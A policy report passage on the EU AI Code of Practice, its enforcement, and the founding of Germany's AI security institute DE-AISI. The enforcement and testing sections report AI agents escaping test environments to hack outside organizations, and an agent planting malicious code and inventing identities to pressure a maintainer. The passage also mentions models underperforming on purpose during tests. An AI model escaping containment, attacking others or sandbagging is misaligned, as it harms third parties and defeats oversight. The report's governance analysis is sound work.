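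Next the company defines levels of capability and the safeguards that each level needs. For example, it might decide that a model needs strong safeguards if it succeeds in 40 of 100 simulated break-ins. The Code also requires a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities, so the company would apply them from 30 successes.

The company then tests a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The testers must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the criminals in the scenario. They must also guard against the model doing badly on purpose. Independent outsiders must test it too, unless it is about as safe as a model that has already passed, or the company has searched for qualified testers and found none. If the model succeeds in 34 break-ins, it falls within the safety margin and needs the strong safeguards.

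The company could train the model to refuse requests for attack software, block suspicious conversations, and initially give access only to vetted security firms. It has to check that these measures work even when people try to get around them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, it must not release the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

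The company must also protect the model against theft. It has to plan for dishonest insiders and for at least a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Security Level 5, the SL5 Task Force's standard, is meant to keep out states, which are much stronger attackers.

By the day of release, the company gives the AI Office a report on why it considers the risk acceptable. The full report can be up to 15 working days late if the company sends a shorter one at once and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The AI Office does not have to approve the model before release.

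If criminals later use the model to cause serious and irreversible disruption at a hospital, the company must report this within two days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is five days for other serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

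The procedure's main weakness is that companies choose their own levels. A competitor could set the limit at 60 break-ins and release an equally capable model without the strong safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must at least fix the levels in advance, which stops them from relaxing a limit just before a release. They can still revise their frameworks later, but they must record what they changed and why, and show the AI Office the new version within five working days.

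### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. The two German signatories are Aleph Alpha, whose interests the German government considered when it opposed binding rules in 2023, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. The safety chapter probably matters little to either, because its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. They asked the Commission to adjust the Act's computing threshold before it covered hundreds of models.

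Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI called the copyright rules an overreach and signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets its duties on copyright and transparency. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the signatories either, although Peukert had presented the third draft to Alibaba. All four companies still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

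### Did industry weaken the Code?

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both investigate lobbying, accused technology companies of weakening the drafts. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) summarizes their findings. Model developers, including 15 American companies, had special workshops with the chairs. Other participants had limited access, and at their workshops could mostly just use emojis to vote for questions and comments.

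A Commission spokesperson replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had been able to take part through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, in which developers were invited to separate workshops in addition to the general meetings. The Commission explains there that the Code is mainly addressed to developers. That is a better defence, because drafters who want to know whether a test is practicable have to ask the people who would run it.

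Peukert, one of the chairs, lists at least nine meetings with AI and software companies and five with publishers, the German news agency dpa and other rights holders. The chairs of the safety groups may have divided their time differently.

Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports a planned complaint to the European Ombudsman that these firms had conflicts of interest.

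The Code's text is better evidence of weakening than the number of meetings. Civil society groups complained in a joint letter, published by the American digital-rights organization CDT (2025), that the third draft mentioned fundamental rights only for information. Members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law, as ANSA (2025) reported. WITNESS, a human rights organization, criticized the move away from outside testing as the default.

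The final version addresses some of these complaints by requiring outside testing, with the two exceptions described above, and by making developers consider risks to fundamental rights when they draw up their lists of risks. But such risks are not among the four that every developer must assess, so a company may conclude that its model poses no such risks. The Code also defines a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, which excludes much of the discrimination that groups such as AlgorithmWatch investigate.

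Dawn reported that EU officials denied industry pressure had weakened the text. The chairs of the safety chapter wrote that they had made "difficult trade-offs" and dealt with "challenging legal constraints". Industry pressure may explain some passages, and these trade-offs and constraints may explain others. Critics can show that the third draft gave less weight to rights than they wanted, but not that a company's demand was the reason.

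### Does it go beyond the law?

Other critics thought the Code too strict. The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing it. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the Bundestag's register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" that would hamper innovation in Europe.

The usual reply is that a voluntary document cannot exceed the law. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Code creates no binding obligations and describes itself as guidance on existing duties. This is formally correct, and a large company can decline to sign, as Meta did.

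The objection is partly valid in practice. The Act requires developers to test their models but does not settle whether outsiders must test them too, while the Code normally requires both. A company that does not sign the Code must persuade the AI Office that its own approach is good enough. Officials will probably compare that approach with the Code, so the Code can affect companies that never agreed to it. The Code can also be stricter than the Act on outside testing and still be weaker than rights groups wanted.

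### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from GPAI developers, evaluate their models, restrict the sale of those models in the EU, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* says that refusing an information request is an offence in itself. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can also demand access to a model, including its source code, if the developer's answers are insufficient.

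The EU sent the first requests that month to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Two incidents had made the requests urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then announced that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organizations.

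OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

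A case would be legally difficult because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the law covers this.

The Code is clearer on this point. Its signatories, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, recognize that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must consider loss of control in every assessment, and the Code lists isolating a model so that it cannot escape as one of the protections. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If a court decided that the exemption covers these tests, the companies might have broken their commitments under the Code without breaking the law.

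Staffing is another constraint. When the Code appeared, its safety chairs supported a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. In June 2026 the unit had just over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have only about 80. The chairs had also asked for a channel for company employees to report violations, and the AI Office has since opened one.

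### German speakers in the AI Office and its scientific panel

Kilian Gross, the best-known German in the AI Office until he left, led the team that drafted the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act and later became the office's deputy director. In November 2025 the Commission named him director for enabling and emerging technologies, according to MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025). He now oversees work on supercomputers, quantum technology and chips.

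German speakers are easier to find on the scientific panel, which the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. Its 60 independent experts can warn the AI Office about systemic risks, and the office can appoint some of them to evaluate a model. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel, and the European Commission's list shows that Germany has all three of its places:

- Mario Fritz works at CISPA in Saarbrücken.
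- Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research in London, which tests models for scheming.
- Judith Simon is a professor of the ethics of information technology in Hamburg.

Samwald and Charlotte Stix are the Austrian members, and Vincent Lenders is the only one from Switzerland.

Counting the panel's German experts by nationality leaves out some of the most relevant people, including Maksym Andriushchenko and Sahar Abdelnabi, who lead safety groups in Tübingen but are on the panel as nationals of Ukraine and Egypt. Research institutes in Germany therefore supply more of the panel's expertise on AI agents than its three German places suggest.

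On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on model monitoring, self-improving AI systems, and incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Members serve for two years in a personal capacity. They only advise, so the Commission still decides whether to open a case against OpenAI or Anthropic.

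## The campaign for a German AI security institute, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Germany signed an international statement in support of AI security institutes, but it took two more years to decide to create its own. In the meantime KIRA, researchers from DFKI and CISPA, and part of the German AI industry called for a German institute. The government made its decision about two months after Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, and the digital minister named that model when he explained the decision. The institute, DE-AISI, formally started in Berlin on 31 August 2026. Its mandate is close to KIRA's proposal, but it began inside two existing authorities, whereas KIRA wanted a separate company.

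### From Seoul to the first proposals

The Seoul statement, which Germany signed with nine other countries and the EU, did not clearly oblige it to set up an institute of its own. Pralle and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, describe the statement as a commitment to support the development of such institutes and the networks between them. A government could arguably do that by helping other countries' institutes. Fox and Leicht read the statement more strictly, as a recommendation that states set up their own. In March 2025 they pointed out that Germany and Italy were the only signatories outside the international network of institutes.

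KIRA's campaign began on 21 October 2024 with an article by Privitera and Leicht. They praised governments that had quickly set up AI security authorities and hired leading technical experts, and wrote that Germany showed far too little of this determination. The timing was poor, because the governing coalition collapsed about two weeks later and Germany did not have a majority government again until May 2025.

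In early 2025, German AI scientists published an open letter asking for an institute. According to Fox and Leicht, the signatories warned that a "second wave" of institutes was forming abroad while Germany still had no coordinated approach.

KIRA presented its own design for the institute on 17 March 2025. The institute would have at most three tasks: spotting new AI trends and their political consequences early, advising the government on AI and national security, and doing technical research on threats that involve AI. Fox and Leicht argued that the EU's AI Office could not do this work for Germany because it has no mandate for national security.

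KIRA sent the paper the same day to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the ministries then responsible for the economy and for digital affairs, all part of an outgoing government. The lobby register does not list the interior ministry, which now shares responsibility for DE-AISI, as a recipient. Civil servants mostly stay when ministers change, so the paper may still have reached people who later worked on the institute, but the register only records where KIRA sent it.

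### A narrow institute or a broad one

In October 2025 seven researchers proposed a broader German AI Safety Institute (DAISI). They were Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of DFKI, two researchers from CISPA, and one each from Oxford and Freiburg. In CERTAIN's account, Baum describes the institute as a "roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, AI companies, German industry, universities, public authorities and politics. He did not want another centre that would fragment German research further.

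The DFKI researchers also wanted the institute to cover more subjects. According to Wählisch, these included data privacy and ethical questions, how people supervise AI systems, and what happens when employers, hospitals, public offices or the police use AI.

If a hospital used a language model to decide which patients see a doctor first, the institute in the DAISI plan could study whether the model disadvantages some groups of patients and whether the nurses notice its mistakes. KIRA's institute would leave these questions to others and would study the model only if, for example, a foreign state could manipulate it.

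The broad version would examine AI where most people encounter it, and it would suit a country whose researchers mostly work on trustworthy AI. But other German authorities already deal with data protection and employment law, while in 2025 hardly anyone in the government could test whether a new model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. An institute with a few dozen people would also struggle to do both kinds of work. The narrow version is better for addressing catastrophic risk, though it does not address the complaint of digital-rights groups that safety work neglects present harms.

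### Mythos and the decision of June 2026

Neither plan led to any visible decision for months. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking capabilities, only to selected organizations. According to CERTAIN, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release. Fox and Leicht had warned a year earlier that Germany could not rely on its allies to share security findings in time. German officials now had to depend on others for information about a model that might be used against German banks.

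CERTAIN reported that BSI, the digital ministry and the interior ministry were already in talks. On 7 May the German AI Association wrote to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and nine ministries. According to its lobby register entry, it asked for a national institute to prepare Germany for AI-enabled cyberattacks (KI Bundesverband's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026)). Among its other requests, the association, many of whose members sell AI, wanted Germany and Europe to build their own AI systems for cyber defence.

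The National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, approved the institute on 8 June. It had first assessed what the most advanced AI models meant for Germany's cybersecurity, according to The Daily Tribune's *Germany to create AI safety agency*. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the institute would pool capacity for analysing modern AI models and their risks. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said on 9 June that it would follow the British model, quickly test new models such as Claude Mythos, and advise the government. The news agency dpa also reported the plan in *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

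Bitkom (2026) welcomed the decision the same day and said that Germany was catching up with Britain, the United States and France. The association also published a detailed design, *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, which opens by citing Mythos as proof that AI now affects national security. In it, Bitkom noted that the government was already planning an institute and that important questions about its structure were still open. The paper was therefore an attempt to shape the institute, and probably came too late to influence whether Germany would have one.

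Bitkom opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023. An institute that tests models and advises ministers is much easier for companies to accept than such rules, particularly if it stays out of consumer protection, data protection and employment law, as Bitkom asked. Safety groups and industry could therefore support the same institute for different reasons.

### The British example

Almost everyone in the German debate pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. Fox and Leicht put its staff at over 100 in March 2025, and Bitkom put it at over 250 in 2026. The institute has an annual budget of £66 million (about €76 million) and priority access to the state's computing capacity.

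Bitkom attributes the institute's success mainly to its staff. In its first eleven weeks it recruited well-known researchers and specialists from leading AI companies, with personal help from the prime minister. They then published research at the main AI conferences. In Bitkom's view, companies voluntarily show the institute unreleased models because they benefit from its expertise.

Bitkom concluded that Germany should first find a technical director with an international reputation, who would then choose the founding team. It also wanted the government to release the institute's money in stages, as it hired good people, so that it wouldn't fill posts with weaker candidates just to use up its budget. But good candidates may hesitate to join an institute whose funding depends on its success in hiring others.

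The British budget comes to roughly €300,000 per employee, including computing and all other costs. At that rate, the €60 million a year that KIRA proposed would pay for about 200 employees. KIRA took the €60 million figure from Britain's expected spending at the time.

### What they asked for and what they got

The KIRA column below combines Fox and Leicht's article with KIRA's later register entry. The last column describes the government's position in autumn 2026, mainly as Pralle and colleagues report it.

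| | KIRA | Bitkom | German government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Early warning, advice, technical research | Model tests, safety research, regular reports to ministries | Model tests, analysis of risks and opportunities, advice |
| Independence from regulators | Independent institute, clearly separate from BNetzA | No regulatory powers, no overlap with BSI or BNetzA | No regulatory powers, but BSI and BNetzA form its core |
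| Legal form | Federally owned company | Federally owned company | Open |
| Pay | Exemption from federal limits | Exemption from federal limits | Open |
| Budget | About €60 million a year | At least €100 million for the first two years, then €75 million a year | Not published |
| Range of risks | AI threats to national security | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, mass manipulation | Cybersecurity and loss of control, with more subjects to follow |
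| Location | No preference | No preference | Berlin for the first phase |

The government accepted the parts it could introduce quickly. Without a new law, it could declare that the institute would not regulate anyone and ask two authorities to work together. A company with its own pay rules requires legislation and a budget, and the government postponed both. In a July reply to parliament, it said it could not yet give details of the long-term legal structure. Pralle and colleagues still called the legal form undecided when they revised their report in mid-October.

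The institute's range of subjects may end up closer to the DAISI plan than to KIRA's. The digital ministry has announced a second phase with more staff and subjects, in which the institute will also study the opportunities of AI and share security findings with business and civil society. The ministry has not specified the limits of this wider scope.

It is also unclear which models the institute will test. The AI Act's stricter duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Pralle and colleagues want DE-AISI to look at specialized models too, such as a genome-trained model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Such a model might be useless as a chatbot and need far less computing power than the Act's threshold. But the institute would not have enough staff to examine every specialized model, so it would need some way of choosing.

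### Why the legal form matters

German authorities pay staff on public-sector pay scales. A limited company (GmbH) does not have to follow these scales, even if the government owns it. But the *Besserstellungsverbot* (ban on preferential treatment) stops federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. A federally owned company therefore gains little freedom over pay unless a law exempts it.

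The Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation (SPRIND), which the federal government owns and uses to fund risky innovation projects, has such a law. The 2023 act lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay more when there are compelling reasons.

Suppose, for illustration, that DE-AISI wants to hire a researcher who earns €180,000 at an AI company for a post that pays €90,000 on the federal scale. Neither an ordinary authority nor a federally owned company without an exemption could match the researcher's salary. A company with SPRIND's rules could if it had a compelling reason, and it would not have to wait for a ministry to agree. A delay would matter because a candidate with several offers may not be available three months later.

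SPRIND may also keep 30 percent of its annual allocation for later years, whereas federal funding normally has to be spent within the year. For KIRA's €60 million, that would be €18 million. If a company postponed an important model from November to February, the institute could save the money for testing it.

One objection to a company is that it would be further from democratic control than an authority. Pralle and colleagues reply that the government, as the only shareholder, would appoint the director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information. But a minister might also use those instructions to stop an embarrassing report, which would undermine the institute's independence. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute and gave more weight to innovation and competitiveness in its mission. Wählisch thinks stable funding and the freedom to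 publish inconvenient findings would give DE-AISI some protection against this kind of political intervention, but a GmbH would not automatically have either.

The British institute that campaigners want to copy is part of a government department, not a company, and still pays more than the rest of the civil service. So the exemptions matter more than the legal form, and Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that a body under public law might get similar ones. The main argument for a GmbH is that the German government has already set up SPRIND as one and could largely reuse the law.

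### Why companies might withhold their models

The most capable models come from foreign companies, none of which has to show DE-AISI an unreleased model. The institute's link to two regulators, BSI and Bundesnetzagentur, could make these companies less willing to do so. BSI has its own powers to enforce information security law. On 29 July, a month before DE-AISI's formal start, Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced its key role in implementing the AI Act.

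A developer might let DE-AISI test a model three weeks before release, and the testers might find that the model is better at attacking power stations than the developer thought. If BNetzA's enforcement officials learn of this, they can ask the European Commission to use its powers against the developer, provided this is necessary for their own supervision of the German market. By taking part, the developer would have given the regulator evidence against itself. Its lawyers would probably advise it to delay testing until the model was on sale.

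BSI has publicly described DE-AISI as non-regulatory, which Pralle and colleagues find promising. They suggest going further and having DE-AISI share only general findings about AI risks with BSI and BNetzA, not confidential information about particular companies. This would be hard to arrange while the two authorities provide the institute's core, since the testers presumably remain their employees.

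Strict separation also has a drawback, because testers who found that a model could black out a city would want someone to be able to stop its release. Wählisch asks which authority could then demand changes, and when the institute would have to inform the public. He warns that without a formal route from a finding to a decision, the institute's research might change nothing. A sensible compromise would be to publish a list of the few findings that the institute must pass on, such as an immediate danger to life. Developers would then know which findings could be passed on before they shared a model.

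Companies also have reasons other than regulation to withhold models. They may worry about leaks or be in a hurry. Pralle and colleagues cite recent reporting that even the British institute, which has no power to punish anyone, may have difficulty getting access before release. An independent DE-AISI would remove the regulatory reason for refusing, but it would still need experts whom companies want to work with.

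### The contest between cities

By the summer of 2026, politicians were arguing more publicly about where to put the institute than about what it should do. Bavaria wanted it in Munich, and individual members of the Bundestag proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. In Bonn, it could be located beside BSI's headquarters.

Saarland campaigned hardest to host the institute. Its minister-president, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, possibly including the institute's rent for a time, and several research institutions supported the bid in a letter. In August the opposition Christian Democrats in the state parliament also called for Saarbrücken. The city has DFKI, CISPA, two Max Planck institutes and branches of both authorities involved. The BSI branch has about 30 employees and two units for AI, according to *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, a presentation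 by a BSI official (Kühn, 2025). Some of the people DE-AISI most needs may therefore already be in Saarbrücken.

According to the news item *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026), Politico's technology newsletter reported on 28 August that the government had chosen Berlin for the institute. The official announcement followed three days later. The government apparently wanted the institute close to the ministries.

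Pralle and colleagues agree with the choice of Berlin. If the institute's main job is to advise the government, its staff will often have to discuss secret material at short notice, which is easier if they work in the same city. The government gave similar reasons for moving the headquarters of its foreign intelligence service from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin. The case for Saarbrücken is stronger if the institute will mainly be a laboratory, because testers need computers and colleagues more than access to ministers.

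The decision covers only the first phase. Saarland's economics minister said he would have preferred one decision for the whole institute and that the state would try again for the second phase.

### How much did the campaign matter?

KIRA called for the institute 15 months before the government approved it. As KIRA had proposed, the institute advises the government, does not regulate, and started with a focus on national security. These similarities do not by themselves show that KIRA persuaded the government.

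But KIRA had openly taken these features from Britain, and Wildberger named the British institute as the model, so German officials could have copied them without reading KIRA's work. The proposals that KIRA adapted to Germany are a better test of its influence. KIRA wanted the institute to be a company like SPRIND, but the government has not adopted this. It also wanted a clear division of labour between the institute and BNetzA. The government formally kept their tasks separate but made BNetzA half of the institute's core.

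The timing also suggests that Mythos prompted the decision. The government made no public decision for almost two years after the Seoul statement and about a year after KIRA's proposal. It then decided within about two months of the model's appearance, after a cybersecurity assessment, and the minister said that one purpose of the institute was to test such models quickly. The change of government and the creation of a digital ministry in 2025 may explain part of the delay, but not why the decision came in June 2026.

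Industry is less likely to have decided the matter. The German AI Association wrote to the government only a month before the decision, when Mythos was already a public issue, and Bitkom's paper took the plan for an institute as given. Their support probably made the decision politically easier, because it was harder to argue that an institute would hurt business.

Mythos alone does not explain why the government responded with an institute rather than just giving BSI more money. The British example made an institute an obvious choice, and the Seoul statement gave officials a commitment to point to. Campaigners had also spent a year and a half explaining what a German version could look like. KIRA and the DAISI researchers can reasonably claim to have helped, but it is impossible to say how much, because officials could have taken the same idea from London.

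KIRA may have had some influence through Bitkom, which represents more than 2,300 companies. Bitkom in its paper and KIRA in the June 2026 version of its register entry both ask for a federally owned company, an exemption from the pay limits and later access to classified information. Fox and Leicht had proposed such a company in a March 2025 article, but did not mention the pay exemption or access to classified information. The overlap suggests that the organizations talked to each other or followed the same discussion, but the dates do not show who had each idea first.

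The second phase will be a better test of German advocates' influence. If DE-AISI becomes a company with SPRIND's freedoms, the British example will not explain that choice, because the British institute is part of a government department. Germans who advocated this model would then have a good claim to influence, though KIRA would share the credit with Bitkom and the Institute for Law & AI.

### Staff, budget and work up to December 2026

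A digital ministry spokesperson said in early August that the institute's core at BSI and BNetzA was already working. The institute formally started on 31 August without a photo call, the news agency dpa-AFX reported. BSI handles cybersecurity and BNetzA covers safety more broadly, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), which calls the institute a "think and do tank". heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026) gives the institute's motto as "AI must remain controllable".

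That motto is closer to the concerns of AI safety groups than the June decision was. In announcing the start, the digital ministry cited recent AI safety incidents and increasingly concrete risks from loss of control. Weeks earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organizations. A German ministry would have been unlikely to write about loss of control in 2020, when the idea had few advocates in the country, but here too events are a simpler explanation than lobbying.

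The government did not say how many people would work at the institute or how much it would cost. Neither ministry had answered a question about this by 1 September, according to *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), on the news page of the software company Fame Systems. No figures appear to have become public by early December.

BSI's spending is due to rise in 2027, but the federal budget plan does not show in detail how the additional money will be divided, as Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026) notes. BSI's other duties are also growing, so the increase cannot be assumed to be for DE-AISI.

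The only work described in any detail is technical exchange with Britain, France and the EU's AI Office. The institute does not seem to have published a test of a model, which is unsurprising after three months. Germany therefore still depends largely on what its partners choose to share, and this dependence was KIRA's main reason for wanting an institute.

Testing will also carry risks. Wählisch describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorized actions on the internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. The institute's own staff discovered the incident, made it public and set out to change their methods. If DE-AISI runs similar tests, it will need staff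 to monitor the agents as they run, which takes more people than writing a report to a minister.

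## How small the field is beside London and San Francisco

Britain's AI Security Institute alone has more than 250 employees, while the German organizations that work mainly on catastrophic risk from AI have about 15 documented posts in total. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how AI safety is defined. Germany publishes slightly more research on AI safety than Britain if the definition includes work on robust and explainable AI.

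### Counting people

Nobody keeps an official register of AI safety workers. A detailed count from September 2025 put the world total at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical research, and the rest did policy, advocacy and similar work. The compiler searched for organizations online, visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety.

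The count listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley at 10 FTE, but one of its researchers put the figure nearer 18. It listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge at 25 FTE, but a staff member there thought that perhaps a quarter of those belonged in the count. The world total is more reliable than any single entry because some of these errors cancel out.

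The list gives the British government's institute 75 full-time equivalents, GovAI 40 and Apollo Research 19. Together these three British organizations make up about an eighth of the world total. The list omits KIRA, CISPA, DFKI and the Tübingen groups.

The organizations' own published figures give a narrow count of about 15 people in Germany: five in Andriushchenko's group in Tübingen, five in Abdelnabi's group there (including two interns), Jonas Geiping, two full-time workers at SAIGE, and 2.25 advocacy posts at KIRA. This leaves out Geiping's staff, Berliners who work remotely for foreign organizations, and DE-AISI, whose staff numbers are not public. Including them, 50 would be a reasonable guess. In Switzerland, Pour Demain and the director of Zurich AI Safety add five or six posts, some of them in Brussels.

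The three British organizations alone have 1.9 FTE per million inhabitants. Germany has 0.2 by the documented count and 0.6 by the guess. Britain therefore has between three and eleven times as many FTE per inhabitant as Germany, even without counting Google DeepMind.

### The same survey in each country

The EA movement's survey of its own members covers all causes, but it asks everyone the same questions. In Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, written for the research organization Rethink Priorities, 34.4 percent of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5 percent in Britain and 7.0 percent in Germany. Dividing each share by the country's population in millions gives

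Britain: 13.5 / 69 ≈ 0.196
United States: 34.4 / 340 ≈ 0.101
Germany: 7.0 / 84 ≈ 0.083

Relative to population, Britain had 2.3 times as many respondents as Germany, but the United States had only 1.2 times as many.

London and the San Francisco Bay Area account for much of the difference. London had 6.7 percent of all respondents, almost as many as all of Germany, and the Bay Area had 5.7 percent. Each had about nine times as many respondents per inhabitant as Germany. Without the Bay Area, the United States would have roughly as many per inhabitant as Germany, and Britain without London would have only about a third more.

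British respondents were also more likely to describe themselves as highly engaged, at 41 percent compared with 28 percent in the rest of Europe. If Germany's share is the same as the rest of Europe's, Britain has about 3.4 times as many highly engaged members per head as Germany.

Participation is voluntary, and Elsey and Moss warn that a keen local organizer can raise a city's share. This matters most for small countries, where a few extra responses change the result, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between London and Germany.

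### What counts as AI safety

Germany compares much better by number of research articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the research centre CSET, publishes tables of AI safety research by country. *AI Safety* ranks Germany third in the world between 2019 and 2024, behind the United States and China and just ahead of Britain.

| | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
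| Articles, 2019 to 2024 | 2,588 | 2,471 | 11,829 |
| Articles per million people | 31 | 36 | 35 |
| Much-cited articles | 264 | 313 | 1,643 |
| Much-cited articles per million people | 3.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

By this measure, Germany has almost caught up with the other two per head, though fewer of its articles are among the most cited. The Technical University of Munich, with 340 articles, is among the ten most productive organizations in the world, but its articles are cited least on average of the ten. The car-parts supplier Robert Bosch, with 93 articles, is among the ten most productive companies.

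These figures depend on a classifier. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that AI safety research has no authoritative definition, so CSET's staff wrote one. They labelled articles by hand, revised the definition several times and then built software to sort the rest. Germany's third place is recent and narrow. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, with data up to 2023, placed Britain ahead of Germany. ETO counts only articles in English, so it probably misses some German work, though computer scientists in Germany publish mostly in English.

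The broadest count would start from university posts. Since 2019 the federal government has funded 150 additional AI professorships at 49 universities, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German government-backed AI network. Nobody seems to have sorted them by relevance to safety. If one in ten of the professors worked on reliability or security, each with a team of five, they and their teams would total 90 people, six times the documented narrow count.

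The same network lists 65 publicly funded groups led by young researchers. About a dozen of their titles mention transparency, robustness, uncertainty or something similar, including that of a project on trustworthy reinforcement learning in Saarbrücken. None of the titles is about people losing control of an AI system.

The narrow count is between 15 and 50 people, and the broad one is probably in the hundreds. The broad count is the better estimate of how many people in Germany could test a robust image classifier, but it would badly overstate how many could tell a minister whether a new model might deceive its testers.

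Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for many years, objects to the broad use of the term "AI safety". He told Semafor that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly should have different names (Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). The opposite argument is that a narrow definition excludes useful researchers and makes safety measures look like a concern only for people who expect extinction. Both arguments concern how to recruit and persuade people, and neither settles what a headcount should include.

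The narrow definition also has a practical flaw. People who compile directories look for organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, usually in English. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *Communities*, for example, lists SAIGE, AI Safety Saarland and Zurich AI Safety, all with English names. A professor in Darmstadt who studies unsafe chatbots is much harder to find this way.

Such directories miss people in other countries too. In 2026, ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, accepted 999 papers that an AI model classified as AI safety research based on their titles and abstracts. Of the 954 with full text available, only 150 had a link to a known safety organization or funder. Most published safety research therefore comes from outside the organizations in the 2025 count.

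### Two think tanks and their money

In 2024 the Berlin think tank interface had an income of €1.86 million from 27 funders. Its accounts list spending of €2.3 million in one table and €2.5 million in another. CSET in Washington is a fair comparison because it also studies several technologies and their consequences for security. It began in 2019 with a five-year grant of $55 million from Open Philanthropy, about €10 million a year.

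CSET's yearly average from this one grant was therefore more than five times interface's total income and nearly 60 times KIRA's donations in 2025. A founding grant is not directly comparable to a year's accounts, but the real gap was probably larger because CSET also had other funding. The United States has four times as many people as Germany, which would explain most of the difference between these two think tanks. But Washington has many other well-funded institutes, while interface is already one of the larger technology think tanks in Berlin.

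Britain has also attracted much larger sums from companies. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a £100 million laboratory for AI and biosecurity, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab*. Ten days earlier, Koopman had reported a $250 million investment by Nvidia in British AI safety research in *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (2026). Either sum would pay for interface for decades. The drawback, as the second headline suggests, is that a country can end up relying on foreign companies to study the risks of those companies' products.

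Germany's public funding is closer to Britain's. CISPA's planned increase of €45 million a year is more than half the British institute's annual budget of about €76 million. As with the articles, though, Germany does well only when the field is defined broadly.

### Possible causes

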